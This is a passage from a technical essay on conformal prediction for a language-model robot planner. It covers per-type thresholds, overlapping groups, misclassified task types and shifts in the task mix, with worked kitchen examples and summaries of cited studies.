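### A stricter target for dangerous tasks

Each threshold depends only on its own type's scores, so alpha can differ between types. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives each group its own error target and searches for each group's threshold separately. An owner might accept a 10 percent miss rate on requests for drinks and 1 percent on anything that involves heat.

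A target miss rate of 1 percent requires at least 99 labelled examples, which take about 22 minutes to label for single-step tasks. With exactly 99, the threshold is the highest score among them. Coverage then averages 99 percent, but one calibration set in 20 gives less than 97 percent, so its miss rate is more than three times the target. A target of 0.1 percent (alpha = 0.001) requires at least 999 examples and nearly four hours of labelling.

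The robot could instead always ask about dangerous tasks. This takes no calibration data, only a rule that recognizes them. If the robot gets one hazardous request a day, it asks one question a day, which seems a small burden for preventing a kitchen fire. Calibrating a rare, dangerous type lets the robot do more of those tasks without asking, so the case for it depends on how much the owner minds being asked. The case is much stronger for a robot in a restaurant kitchen, where nearly every request involves heat.

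Some owners may care more about the size of the damage than the number of misses. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and Bates describe, limits the average loss instead of the miss rate, provided that the loss never rises as the set grows. Suppose a miss counts 10 on a stove task and 1 on any other task of the same type, and the limit on the average loss is 0.10. Calibration then needs at least (10 − 0.1)/0.1, or 99, examples, as many as a miss rate of 1 percent needs. The owner also has to know the largest possible loss beforehand, and *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* notes that the largest loss in the calibration sample is not a substitute.

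### KnowNo's tabletop experiments

Ren and colleagues' simulation of a robot arm with blocks and bowls amounts to separate calibration by type, though they never use the word "Mondrian". Each of its three settings had one kind of ambiguity: in an object's name (attribute), a number (numeric) or a position (spatial).

Each setting had its own distribution of tasks, a target success rate of 85 percent and 200 trials per method. KnowNo's success rate was closer to the target overall than any other method's. A method in which the language model listed the options it rated as possible succeeded on only 35 percent of spatial tasks.

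| Setting | Tasks in which the robot asked | Average number of options in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 18% | 1.18 |
| Spatial | 69% | 2.23 |
| Numeric | 79% | 2.17 |

Ren and colleagues describe the spatial setting as the most ambiguous, yet the robot asked for help more often in the numeric setting. The set sizes help explain why. If no set was empty, the robot offered about 2.8 options per question in the spatial setting and 2.5 in the numeric setting.

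In a further experiment, a two-armed robot received only ambiguous instructions, such as a request to pass an object to a person without saying where the person stood. With the same 85 percent target, the planner chose correctly in 84 percent of tasks and asked for help in 92 percent.

These results suggest that a planner can reach similar success rates on easy and hard task types if each type has its own threshold. Ren and colleagues did not run the three settings with a pooled threshold, so the results don't show how much separate thresholds help. The experimenters had also sorted the tasks in advance, so the planner never had to identify which setting it was in.

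Coverage can still be uneven within each task type. The spatial type mixes "next to", which could mean any of four sides, with "lateral to", which could mean only left or right. When a person is equally likely to mean any of four sides, a set with three of them contains the intended side 75 percent of the time. The spatial type can reach 85 percent coverage overall by covering "lateral to" almost always and "next to" less often. An owner could split the type in two, but each half would have fewer calibration tasks.

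### Thresholds by kind of action

The owner can also group tasks by their correct action, which gives label-conditional coverage. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), Vovk recommends it for controlling the equivalents of false positive and false negative rates. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a medical classifier that should be right 95 percent of the time both for patients with cancer and for patients without it.

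The procedure has to change because the planner doesn't know the correct action when it chooses. The owner first sorts possible actions into kinds, such as fetching something, heating something, throwing something away, and "an option not listed here". Each kind's threshold comes from the calibration tasks whose correct action was of that kind. For a new task, the planner compares each option with the threshold for that option's kind, so one task can involve several thresholds.

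Suppose the cutoff is 0.10 for heating and 0.40 for fetching. The model gives 0.38 to bringing the person the plastic bowl, 0.30 to microwaving the plastic bowl, and 0.13 to microwaving the metal bowl. Both microwave options stay in the set, but the fetching option drops out even though the model ranked it first.

This protects a person who wants something heated, because the set will rarely leave that action out. It does little for a person who wants something else. If the metal bowl had received 0.05 in this example, the set would have contained only the plastic bowl in the microwave, and the robot would have acted on that second choice without asking. Types based on the input are better for guarding against dangerous actions.

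The letters A to E cannot serve as task types, because KnowNo shuffles its options. Grouping the 400 calibration tasks by letter would give five random samples of about 80 tasks each, and their thresholds would differ mostly by chance. The thresholds would differ systematically for a model biased towards certain letters, such as GPT-3.5. Separate thresholds for each letter could compensate for that bias, but they would not guarantee coverage on tasks involving microwaves.

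A rare kind of action also causes more trouble than a rare type of task. When a type of task has too few examples, the robot always asks for help, but only on tasks of that type. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that when a kind of action has too few examples, every prediction set includes it. KnowNo adds "an option not listed here" to every task. If that option was correct in fewer than nine of the 400 calibration tasks, it belongs to every set at a 90 percent target, and the robot can never act without asking. This happens when the model's own four options include the right action at least 98 percent of the time, so a model that is very good at proposing actions would make the robot ask about everything. The owner would have to collect extra tasks in which the model's options all fail, or merge the unlisted option with another kind of action.

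### Equal coverage and unequal questions

Even when coverage is equal across task types, the robot can ask for help much more often on one type than another. In the example with clear and ambiguous tasks, it never asks about the clear ones and always asks about the ambiguous ones. Someone whose requests are mostly ambiguous therefore has a robot that rarely works alone.

Spreading the questions evenly across tasks would be worse. In that example the robot asks in 10 percent of tasks, so it would ask about one in ten clear tasks and one in ten ambiguous ones. Coverage on ambiguous tasks would fall from 100 to about 35 percent, and clear tasks would gain almost nothing because the robot is already right on 98 percent of them. The robot should ask when the model's confidence cannot separate the right action from the wrong ones.

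The objection is stronger when the person tires of answering. Inferring task success from coverage assumes that the person always picks the correct option, but someone asked about every hazardous request may start tapping the first option. Separate thresholds concentrate the questions on the hard task types, so careless answers do the most damage there. An owner can measure how often the person answers carelessly by mixing in a few tasks with known answers, then decide whether a better prompt or model for that type would help more than a stricter threshold.

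It also matters whether the types separate tasks or people. The planner may interpret one household member's requests less accurately, perhaps because that person is a child or a non-native speaker. With a pooled threshold, that person gets more wrong actions than the others. If the owner makes each speaker a type with its own threshold, that person gets as few wrong actions as everyone else but more questions, so the robot still serves them less well. No choice of threshold removes the difference, because it comes from the model's confidences. Extra questions are clearly better than wrong actions when a request involves heat or knives, but some people would rather get the wrong drink now and then than answer more questions.

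## Overlapping task types and types with few examples

Suppose a robot is told "Warm up the bowl" in a kitchen with a plastic bowl and a metal bowl. This is a kitchen task that involves heat and an ambiguous object. Mondrian calibration gives each task type its own threshold, but it requires every task to belong to exactly one type. An owner who cares about all three properties must treat each combination as a separate type.

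Three yes-or-no properties make eight combinations. In this invented example, 400 calibration tasks from one home fall into them as follows, with a 90 percent target:

| Kitchen | Heat | Ambiguous object | Calibration tasks | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 | None, always ask |
| Yes | Yes | No | 24 | 23rd smallest |
| Yes | No | Yes | 40 | 37th smallest |
| Yes | No | No | 130 | 118th smallest |
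| No | Yes | Yes | 2 | None, always ask |
| No | Yes | No | 8 | None, always ask |
| No | No | Yes | 32 | 30th smallest |
| No | No | No | 158 | 144th smallest |

Three combinations have fewer than nine tasks each, so the robot asks for help with every task in them. Asking does little harm for "Warm up the bowl", but the robot would also ask about "Switch off the iron" when there is only one iron in the house. For clear heat tasks in the kitchen, the threshold is the second-highest of 24 scores, and one in 20 calibration sets would give these tasks less than 82 percent coverage.

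Each additional property doubles the number of combinations. Ten properties make 1,024 combinations, and nine tasks for each would mean labelling 9,216 in total. That would take about 35 hours at the speed Ren and colleagues report, and somebody would also have to invent scenes for every combination.

### Coverage for each property

The owner could settle for 90 percent coverage among all kitchen tasks, among all heat tasks, and among all tasks with an ambiguous object. These groups have 200, 40 and 80 calibration tasks, enough to set a threshold for each. But "Warm up the bowl" belongs to all three groups, and the planner can apply only one threshold to it.

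This protects ambiguous heat tasks in the kitchen less than a threshold of their own would. They make up 1.5 percent of all tasks, and a 10 percent miss rate on heat tasks allows misses on 1 percent of all tasks. If all those misses were in this group, its miss rate would be 67 percent. With only a marginal guarantee, it could be 100 percent.

### The largest threshold

The simplest solution is to compute a threshold for each group and give each task the largest one among the groups that contain it. Barber and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that this gives at least 90 percent coverage in every listed group whose share of tasks is above a chosen minimum. Every heat task, for example, gets at least the heat threshold, so its prediction set contains everything the heat threshold alone would have kept.

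Suppose the confidence cutoffs are 0.30 for all tasks together, 0.28 for kitchen tasks, 0.20 for ambiguous tasks and 0.15 for heating tasks. "Warm up the bowl" belongs to all of these groups, so it gets the largest of their score thresholds, which corresponds to the lowest confidence cutoff, 0.15. The model gives 0.48 to microwaving the plastic bowl, 0.26 to microwaving the metal one, 0.17 to heating the metal one on the stove, and 0.09 to the other two options combined. With the pooled cutoff of 0.30, only the first option passes, and the robot would microwave the plastic bowl without asking. With the cutoff of 0.15, three options pass, so the robot asks.

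The exact rule first drops any group with too few calibration tasks, which means fewer than 19 when there are 400 tasks and the minimum share is 10 percent. A group that really makes up 10 percent of tasks has at most a 1 in 400 chance of having fewer than 19. To compensate for that chance, the rule uses a slightly higher rank, here the 38th smallest of the 40 heat scores instead of the 37th.

The owner could also list the six-task combination as a group, but the rule would drop it. If the minimum share were 5 percent, the rule would keep any group with five or more tasks, including this one. The combination's threshold would then be infinite, so the robot would always ask about ambiguous heat tasks in the kitchen.

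With this method, coverage often exceeds the target. Barber and colleagues always include the group of all tasks, so no task gets a threshold below the pooled one. In the example, the 158 tasks with none of the three properties keep the cutoff of 0.30, even if 0.45 would be enough for them. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, call the rule potentially "severely conservative" and say it can be infeasible to compute. Four groups take almost no computation, but it becomes a problem when the list contains, for example, every possible neighborhood of similar tasks.

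Even with enough data for Theorem 5 of Barber and colleagues to apply, the method's sets may not be the smallest that cover every group.

### Fitting the threshold with the new task included

Gibbs and colleagues replace the list of thresholds with a formula fitted to the scores. For the kitchen robot, the threshold is the sum of a base value and adjustments for kitchen, heat and ambiguous object. If the base is 0.55 and the adjustments are 0.02, 0.18 and 0.17, the threshold for "Warm up the bowl" is 0.92, so the planner keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.08. This gives the same three options as the largest-threshold rule. But a task with none of the three properties has a confidence cutoff of 0.45 instead of 0.30, so the robot asks less often about routine requests.

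The fit uses quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile instead of an average. At a 90 percent target, each score above its threshold adds 0.9 times its distance from the threshold to the loss, and each score below adds 0.1 times its distance. The fit finds the four numbers that minimize the loss.

A small increase in the heat adjustment lowers the loss by 0.9 per unit for each heat task above its threshold and raises it by 0.1 per unit for each heat task below. The loss is lowest when these changes balance, which happens when one heat task in ten is above its threshold. The same argument applies to the kitchen and ambiguity adjustments and to the base value, which affects all tasks. A single fit therefore puts one task in ten above its threshold in every group, even though the groups overlap.

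This only shows that one heat task in ten is above its threshold among the tasks used for the fit. A new task was not part of the fit, and the threshold will tend to be slightly too low for it. Gibbs and colleagues therefore add the new task to the 400 calibration tasks. The planner does not know the new task's score, so it tries each option in turn:

1. Assume that the option is correct, which gives the new task a score.
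2. Fit the formula to all 401 scores.
3. Keep the option if its score is at most the fitted threshold for the new task.

When the option is correct, the fit treats all 401 tasks alike, so by exchangeability a new heat task is as likely to be above its threshold as any other heat task in the fit. This is the earlier rank argument with a formula in place of a single threshold. If the formula contains only a base value, the method is the same as split conformal prediction.

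Corollary 1 of Gibbs and colleagues guarantees at least 90 percent coverage in every group on the list for any finite number of independently drawn tasks. If the scores have no ties, coverage also exceeds the target by at most the number of groups divided by the expected number of tasks in the group. With four groups, counting the group of all tasks, the limits are:

| Group | Share of tasks | Coverage is between |
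|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 100% | 90% and 91% |
| Kitchen | 50% | 90% and 92% |
| Ambiguous object | 20% | 90% and 95% |
| Heat | 10% | 90% and 100% |

The excess coverage comes from scores exactly on the fitted threshold, which the method counts as covered. A randomized version gives exactly 90 percent coverage in every group, but a robot using it might ask about a request one day and act on the identical request the next. For heat tasks, the ordinary version's excess coverage is probably welcome.

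Both versions guarantee coverage on average over calibration sets. In simulations, Gibbs and colleagues found that coverage stayed close to the target for individual calibration sets, but they did not prove a calibration-conditional guarantee. According to Duchi, methods that refit with each new example cannot have such a guarantee in general.

A planner with five options needs at most five fits with four adjustable numbers each, which takes very little computation compared with a query to a large language model. Gibbs and colleagues also prove that raising an option's score can never bring it into the set, so when there are many options, a search over scores can replace a separate fit for each one.

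### Coverage under other mixes of tasks

The more general theorem behind Corollary 1 guarantees 90 percent coverage when the new task comes from a reweighted version of the calibration population, for every set of non-negative weights that the formula can express. For example, a weight of 3 for heat tasks and 1 for all others describes a home where heat tasks make up a quarter of requests instead of a tenth. The same thresholds still give 90 percent coverage in that home, and the owner doesn't have to say in advance how the mix will change. A later section covers such changes and methods that weight the calibration tasks for one known change.

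The four-part formula cannot express every weighting. It has no term for the combination of heat and ambiguity, so the guarantee does not extend to a home where only that combination becomes more common. Adding such a term would extend the guarantee to the combination, but because it has only eight calibration tasks, the fit would always keep every option for tasks of that kind.

The formula can also use quantities, such as the number of objects on the counter, instead of yes-or-no properties. Coverage then also holds when crowded counters become more common in proportion to the number of objects on them. Gibbs and colleagues tested this on violent crime rates in American communities, using a formula that included the percentages of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian residents. Over 200 random splits of the data, their method reached the 90 percent target when they weighted communities by any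 of the four percentages, and ordinary split conformal prediction did not. Coverage also improved in the communities with the highest share of one racial group, although the formula had no separate term for those communities.

Another test had no reliable group labels at prediction time. The task was to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments a cell had received from a microscope image, and the images came from different laboratory experiments. The threshold formula took as inputs a classifier's predicted probabilities that an image came from each laboratory experiment. Coverage was close to the target in every laboratory experiment and cell type, whereas split conformal coverage varied widely. A planner could use the probability that a request involves heat instead of a yes-or-no rule. The formal guarantee would then apply to tasks weighted by that probability, not to the true heat tasks.

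Adding terms can enlarge the prediction sets and make coverage less even, as happened when Gibbs and colleagues added features unrelated to the scores. If the formula has as many adjustable numbers as there are tasks in the fit, it passes through every score and the method keeps every option. Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty for complexity so that they can use very flexible formulas. Coverage can then fall below 90 percent, but they can estimate the shortfall from the fit. On the crime data, the estimated coverage was low in communities with many older residents, and it closely matched the measured coverage at the two points they checked.

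### One fit for all tasks

A method that needs less computation fits the formula once, to the 400 calibration tasks alone, and uses the resulting thresholds for every new task. Jung, Noarov and colleagues analysed this approach for overlapping groups in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2023). For the kitchen robot, it gives eight thresholds, one for each combination, computed from four fitted numbers.

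The guarantee is approximate because the fit leaves out the new task, so coverage tends to fall slightly short of the target. If the 40 heat tasks overlapped no other group, the fit could set their threshold at the 36th smallest score, which gives average coverage of 36/41, or 87.8 percent. Mondrian calibration would use the 37th and give 90.2 percent. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, the shortfall was notable when the formula had one adjustable number for every 10 or 20 calibration tasks, whereas the four-part formula has one for every 100.

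Jung and colleagues prove that coverage in each group is close to the target for the calibration set actually collected, if the scores are smoothly distributed. The guarantee tightens very slowly as the calibration set grows. In Gibbs and colleagues' restatement, with the unspecified constant set to 1, guaranteeing coverage within five percentage points of the target on heat tasks with 99 percent confidence would take more than a billion calibration tasks. Duchi drops the smoothness assumption and proves a faster rate, which reduces the number to about 38,000 with its own constant set to 1. These figures reflect how weak the theory is for a few hundred tasks and don't measure how well the method performs.

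Duchi tested the single fit on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, with 10,000 calibration images and a formula with 10 numbers. On ten slices of the test data, coverage was about as close to 90 percent as with the method of Gibbs and colleagues, and it varied much less between slices than with one fixed threshold. Overall coverage was slightly below the target with the single fit and slightly above it with the method of Gibbs and colleagues, but the single fit was about 8,000 times faster. This speed-up matters for a classifier that handles millions of images, but not for a robot that handles 20 requests a day.

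"Multivalid" in the title refers to a stronger goal, which a second algorithm in the paper addresses. Coverage should be 90 percent in each group and also among the tasks in that group that receive the same threshold. The useless rule from earlier sections, which keeps either every option or none, fails this requirement because its coverage is zero on the tasks where its threshold excludes every option.

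### Merging types with similar scores

Another way to handle rare types is to merge them. In the kitchen example, when a task involves heat, the owner could ignore which room it is in. There would then be 32 clear tasks involving heat, enough to set a threshold at the 30th smallest score, but only eight ambiguous ones, one short of the minimum.

Ding and colleagues developed an automatic version for classifiers with many classes, which clusters classes whose nonconformity scores have similar distributions and computes one threshold per cluster. The same idea works for task types. The guarantee for each cluster is exact if the owner forms the clusters from separate data, because a cluster is then a larger type fixed in advance. Setting aside this data leaves fewer examples for computing thresholds, which is a problem when examples are scarce.

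The guarantee for each type within a cluster is approximate. Suppose that, for any threshold, the coverage of any two types in the cluster differs by at most 5 percentage points. If the cluster's coverage is 90 percent, every type's coverage is at least 85 percent.

The owner needs data to check this condition, and rare types have the least. With six examples, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample's distribution can differ from its population's, guarantees only that a type's estimated coverage is within 55 percentage points of the true value at every threshold, with 95 percent confidence. With 100 examples, the margin is 14 points, but a type with that many can have its own threshold. The owner therefore has to assume that a rare hazardous type's scores resemble those of the rest of its cluster, which is a poor assumption for a type the owner singled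 out because it is unusual.

Kandinsky conformal prediction, a later method, lets groups overlap and depend on the correct action as well as the input, and lets a task belong partly to a group. An owner could ask for coverage among kitchen tasks in which the right action is to heat something. The guarantee holds with high probability over the calibration set, up to an error that shrinks as the data grow. The method faces the same shortage of examples, since six tasks give little information about where a group's threshold should be.

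### Whether the sets are larger than necessary

A guarantee for every group is less useful if the robot has to ask for help with nearly everything. Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani (2024), in *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction*, argue that methods with group guarantees often produce larger sets than necessary for the same coverage in each group. Their method also starts from a trained model and a nonconformity score, and it searches for the threshold function that gives the smallest average set while keeping coverage at the target in each group.

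They report that on simulated data with group guarantees, their method and the single fit by Jung and colleagues both had nearly perfect coverage in each group, but their method produced much smaller sets, close to the best possible size. In image classification, they matched the conditional coverage of Gibbs and colleagues with smaller sets. They also reduced set sizes for a language model answering multiple-choice questions, a format close to KnowNo's lettered options, though they compared against a different earlier method in that test.

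The guarantee of Gibbs and colleagues holds exactly at any sample size, while the guarantee of Kiyani and colleagues holds up to a finite-sample error. For 40 heat tasks, that difference may matter more than the size of the sets. When Gibbs and colleagues compared three underlying scores on the crime data, their sets were about as large as those from split conformal prediction for two of the scores and smaller for the third. They advise using knowledge of the task to choose terms, since irrelevant terms enlarge the sets.

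A more basic problem, described earlier, is that the smallest sets miss the right answer more often on hard tasks. In an example by Kiyani and colleagues, the noise in the answers has a variance of 2 on half the inputs and 1 on the other half. The smallest sets with 90 percent coverage overall contain the answer for about 88 percent of the noisier inputs and 92 percent of the others.

The same thing would happen inside a group. If an owner requires 90 percent coverage on heat tasks and otherwise wants the smallest sets, most of the misses would fall on ambiguous heat tasks. "Warm up the bowl" could then have a miss rate close to the 67 percent calculated above. Smaller sets are therefore an improvement only if the listed groups include every kind of task the owner wants to protect.

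### Scores that adapt to the task

A designer can change the score instead of the threshold, so that one threshold suits both easy and hard tasks. The score discussed earlier, which adds up probabilities, does this with a fixed rule. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) train a small neural network to do it in *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*.

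Their robot does not ask for help. It plans a path around obstacles and must decide how much room to leave around each one when its sensors are unreliable. Standard conformal prediction gives one safety margin for the whole path, while the learned version computes a margin for each point from 20 features, such as passage width, obstacle density and distance to the nearest obstacle. The margin is wide near doorways and corners and narrow in open areas. A final step adds the same offset, computed from a separate calibration set, to every margin.

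Each method was tested in 1,250 trials across five simulated environments, with glass that the sensors missed, hidden obstacles and errors in the robot's estimate of its own position. The robot succeeded in 91.5 percent of trials with the learned margins, compared with 87.8 percent with a fixed conformal margin. The learned margins lengthened its path by 4.5 percent, compared with 12.2 percent for the fixed margin. With the learned margins, the robot spent more of its path within 20 centimeters of an obstacle (2.9 percent against 1.8) but failed less often, because the margins were wider where they mattered most.

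This is good evidence that an adaptive score can improve both safety and efficiency, but the guarantee is still marginal. The method also computes its single offset from individual points on paths. A path through one of the offices had about 36 points, so 90 percent coverage of points does not mean 90 percent coverage of whole paths.

Duchi describes the general form of this approach, which fits a threshold function on one batch of data and then shifts it by a single constant computed from another. It ensures marginal coverage but, as Duchi notes, does not guarantee even approximate coverage for groups. This matters for a planner that asks for help, because a network trained on few heat tasks could easily produce poor scores for them.

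For classification, Kumar and colleagues weaken even the marginal guarantee by replacing the usual threshold with a weighted average of the usual score, the three below it and the one above it. This lowers the threshold by about one rank on average, which makes the sets smaller and coverage lower, although they describe the result as conservative. With 400 calibration tasks, coverage falls by roughly a quarter of a percentage point. It would fall by about four points if an owner used the same smoothing for a task type with 20 examples.

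A learned score and group thresholds can be used together. The methods of Barber and colleagues and of Gibbs and colleagues accept any score, provided that its training data are separate from the calibration tasks. Gibbs and colleagues combined their method with scores based on quantile regression and on a random forest, which already adapted to each input. Ordinary calibration of those scores left coverage uneven across the features they checked. Their own method brought coverage to at least 90 percent for each feature, with sets of about the same size.

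## Misread types, changing task mixes and new kinds of task

Calibration by type works best when the planner reads each task's type correctly at the start and the kinds of task in the home stay the same as in the calibration set. The classifier or language model that reads the type sometimes gets it wrong. A task can also become hazardous partway through, and requests can change from month to month.

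### When the planner misreads the type

When a classifier assigns the types, the 90 percent guarantee holds for the tasks it puts in each type. But the owner cares about the tasks that really are hazardous, and the classifier may have labeled some of those as another type.

Suppose 5 percent of tasks are hazardous, and the classifier labels a tenth of these as routine but never labels a routine task as hazardous. Coverage is at least 90 percent among the tasks labeled hazardous. The mislabeled tasks are only about one in 190 of those labeled routine, so the planner could miss all of them and still meet the 90 percent guarantee for that group. Coverage of the truly hazardous tasks can then be as low as 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent.

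This worst case is realistic when hazardous tasks are hard. In the earlier set of 380 routine and 20 hazardous calibration tasks, every hazardous score lay above the pooled threshold, and the routine threshold is even lower, so the planner would miss every hazardous task in that set that it read as routine.

False alarms lower the floor further, because easy routine tasks in the "hazardous" group make room for more misses on the hard ones. If h is the share of tasks that are hazardous, a the share that the classifier reads as hazardous, and e the fraction of hazardous tasks that it misreads, then

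miss rate on truly hazardous tasks ≤ e + alpha × a/h.

If the classifier also reads 2 percent of routine tasks as hazardous, a is 6.4 percent, and the floor drops from 81 to 77 percent. A stricter threshold for the hazardous type cannot restore the floor to 90 percent, because the misread tasks alone can account for all of the 10 percent of misses allowed. Protecting the misread tasks through the routine threshold would take an alpha of about 0.05 percent and at least 1,909 routine calibration tasks.

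The owner can instead sort the calibration tasks by hand and use the classifier only for new tasks. The planner then misses a truly hazardous task only if the classifier mislabels it or its score exceeds the hazardous threshold. Each happens at most 10 percent of the time, so coverage is at least 80 percent however many false alarms there are. But the owner loses the guarantee for the tasks that the classifier labels hazardous, taken as a group.

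Errors in the calibration labels also do harm. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) warns that conformal prediction can mislead when clean and contaminated examples are mixed and nobody knows which are which. If a quarter of the "hazardous" calibration tasks are really routine ones with low scores, a 10 percent miss rate over the whole set allows a miss rate of about 13 percent among the truly hazardous tasks.

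### Using the most cautious plausible threshold

If a task's type is uncertain, the planner can use the largest threshold among the types it can't rule out. This resembles Barber and colleagues' rule for overlapping groups, except that here each task has only one type, which is unknown.

Let g be the true type and q_g its threshold, computed from hand-sorted calibration tasks. If g is on the list, the threshold in use is at least q_g, so the prediction set contains every action that q_g would keep. The set built with q_g contains the correct action in at least 90 percent of type-g tasks, so the larger set does too. If the list omits the true type in a fraction e of type-g tasks, coverage is at least 1 − alpha − e.

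Conformal prediction can also produce the list. The owner calibrates the type classifier for 95 percent label-conditional coverage, so that "hazardous" is on the list for at least 95 percent of hazardous tasks, and sets the action thresholds with an alpha of 0.05. The two miss rates then add up to at most 10 percent. Each step needs at least 19 hazardous examples, and the same 19 can be used for both because the rates can be added even if the errors are not independent.

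The extra caution does not always lead to more questions. In the earlier example, the cutoffs were 0.98 for clear tasks and 0.22 for ambiguous ones. If the planner cannot tell which type a clear task is, it uses the cutoff of 0.22, but the task's other options have confidences of 0.02 or less, so the robot still acts without asking. The robot asks an extra question when a routine task has a second option that only the lower cutoff includes.

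An alternative is to weight the types by their probabilities. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier to estimate the probability that a task belongs to each type. They then use the smallest threshold at which the probability-weighted average of the types' coverages reaches the target. This method is less cautious and protects rare types less. If the classifier gives a request a 5 percent chance of being hazardous, a threshold that covers 94.7 percent of routine tasks and no hazardous ones is enough to reach the target.

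Their guarantee holds if the classifier's probabilities are the true ones, or under a weaker condition called multicalibration. Here, that means that in every environment the system might meet, the probabilities are right on average among inputs that receive the same probabilities. This is still demanding, because the same request might be hazardous one time in ten in an office and one time in three in a restaurant, and a classifier that sees only the request cannot give the right probability in both. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which well-trained models tended to be fairly multicalibrated without further processing.

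### When a task reveals its type midway

Someone says "Tidy up after dinner", which does not reveal whether the job will involve the microwave. The owner has sorted the calibration tasks into heat tasks, whose correct sequence of actions includes heating something, and routine tasks, whose correct sequence does not. KnowNo scores a whole task by its lowest confidence at any step. Suppose this gives a cutoff of 0.50 for routine tasks and 0.20 for heat tasks. The planner starts with 0.50 and switches to 0.20 when the microwave comes up at step three.

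A heat task might have correct actions with confidences of 0.40, 0.90 and 0.30. The lowest is above the heat threshold of 0.20, so the task counts as covered in calibration. In use, the planner drops the correct first action because 0.40 is below the routine cutoff. If another option has a confidence of 0.55, the robot carries out that wrong action without asking, two steps before the switch. If every heat task began like this, the planner would fail on all of them, although the heat threshold covers 90 percent when it applies from the start.

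The guarantee for heat tasks holds only if the planner uses the heat threshold, or a larger one, at every step, and a planner that switches to the heat threshold at step three cannot apply it retroactively to step one. Switching is harmless when the new type has the smaller threshold, because the planner was then more cautious than necessary in the early steps.

The cautious rule solves this problem as well. At each step, the planner uses the largest threshold among the types the task could still be. Here it starts at the cutoff of 0.20 and moves to 0.50 only once it has ruled out heat. If the planner never rules out g during a type-g task, the threshold at every step is at least q_g. In at least 90 percent of type-g tasks, the task's score is at most q_g, so the correct action is in the set at every step.

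The argument also requires that the type revealed in use match the one the owner would have assigned in calibration. This holds while the robot is on the correct path, and any task in which the robot leaves that path already counts as a failure under the guarantee.

In the example, the first step now has two options above the cutoff, 0.55 and 0.40, so the robot asks. It would ask the same question on evenings when the tidying turns out to involve no heat. If a type had fewer than nine calibration sequences, the planner would ask at every step until it could rule that type out. An owner who wants fewer questions could make "tidying up" its own type, since the planner can recognize it from the opening instruction. Coverage would then be 90 percent across all tidying, but the misses could again be concentrated on the evenings with heat.

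### When the mix of tasks changes

A robot calibrated in one home may move to another where people cook more. Angelopoulos and colleagues use two groups to show how this kind of change makes a pooled threshold unreliable. If the low-scoring group is more common in calibration than in use, the threshold is too low for the tasks the planner handles.

The set of 380 routine and 20 hazardous tasks shows the size of the effect. With the pooled threshold, coverage was 95 percent on routine tasks and zero on hazardous ones. If those rates persist, overall coverage depends on the hazardous share in the new home:

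| Hazardous share of tasks in use | Overall coverage, pooled threshold | Overall coverage, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (as in calibration) | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 76.0% | 90.1% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 90.3% |
| 100% | 0% | 90.5% |

Separate thresholds keep the average guarantee in every row, because each type's coverage stays at 90 percent or more whatever the mix. The owner doesn't need to know the new mix or notice that it has changed.

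This works only if the tasks within each type stay the same. In an earlier example, half the microwave tasks were requests to heat soup and had 100 percent coverage, and the other half concerned bowls and had 80 percent. In a home where nine in ten concern bowls, coverage of microwave tasks falls from 90 to 82 percent. Coverage can also fail if the same request comes to mean something else, for instance if a new member of the household uses the metal bowl for everything.

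### Weighting the calibration tasks for a known change

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs change but the relation between inputs and correct answers does not. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to keep the average guarantee in this case without a separate threshold for each type. They weight each calibration score by its input's probability in use divided by that input's probability in calibration. If only the mix of types has changed, the weight is the type's new share divided by its old one.

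Suppose the share of hazardous tasks rises from 5 to 20 percent, and every hazardous task scores above every routine one. Each hazardous calibration task then has weight 0.20/0.05, or 4, and each routine one has weight 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. The 380 routine tasks have a total weight of 320, and the 20 hazardous ones have a total weight of 80. The new task's weight is added to the total with an infinite score, just as the new task accounts for the extra 1 in n + 1 when there are no weights.

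To reach 90 percent of the total, the threshold has to cover all the routine tasks and 11 of the 20 hazardous ones. Weighting brings overall coverage in the new home back to about 91 percent, but coverage of hazardous tasks is only about 55 percent, so the misses are still concentrated on that type.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, with a test set skewed towards some inputs. At a 90 percent target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2 percent on average over 5,000 random splits, and the weighted version covered 90.8 percent. With weights estimated from the unlabelled test inputs, coverage was 91.0 percent.

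Coverage also varied more from split to split with the weighted method, because the threshold depends heavily on a few scores. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective number of calibration tasks as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran the ordinary method with only that many calibration points and no shift, the spread was almost the same. For the kitchen robot's 400 tasks, the rule gives:

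| Hazardous share of tasks in use | Weight of each hazardous task | Effective number of calibration tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 400 |
| 20% | 4 | 271 |
| 50% | 10 | 76 |
| 100% | 20 | 20 |

In the last row, the weighted threshold uses only the 20 hazardous tasks, so it equals the Mondrian threshold for that type.

*Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Bhattacharyya and Barber, 2024) analyses changes in the mix of types using a slightly simpler version of the method, which leaves out the new task's own weight. Coverage can then fall below the target by at most the largest value, across types, of a type's new share divided by its number of calibration tasks. In the example, this is 0.20/20, or one percentage point. The loss can depend on the smallest type even when the others are large. In a simulation designed to be as hard as possible, coverage fell about as much when one type had a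 single calibration example as when every type had only one.

Their threshold is the same for every task, so the planner needs the new share of each task type but not the type of each request. An owner who estimates these shares from 100 requests in the new home, labeled with their types but not their correct actions, loses at most about one more percentage point. The owner can also estimate the shares by averaging the probabilities from Wang and colleagues' classifier over a batch of requests, if those averages are right for the home.

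### How far one weighted calibration set can be off

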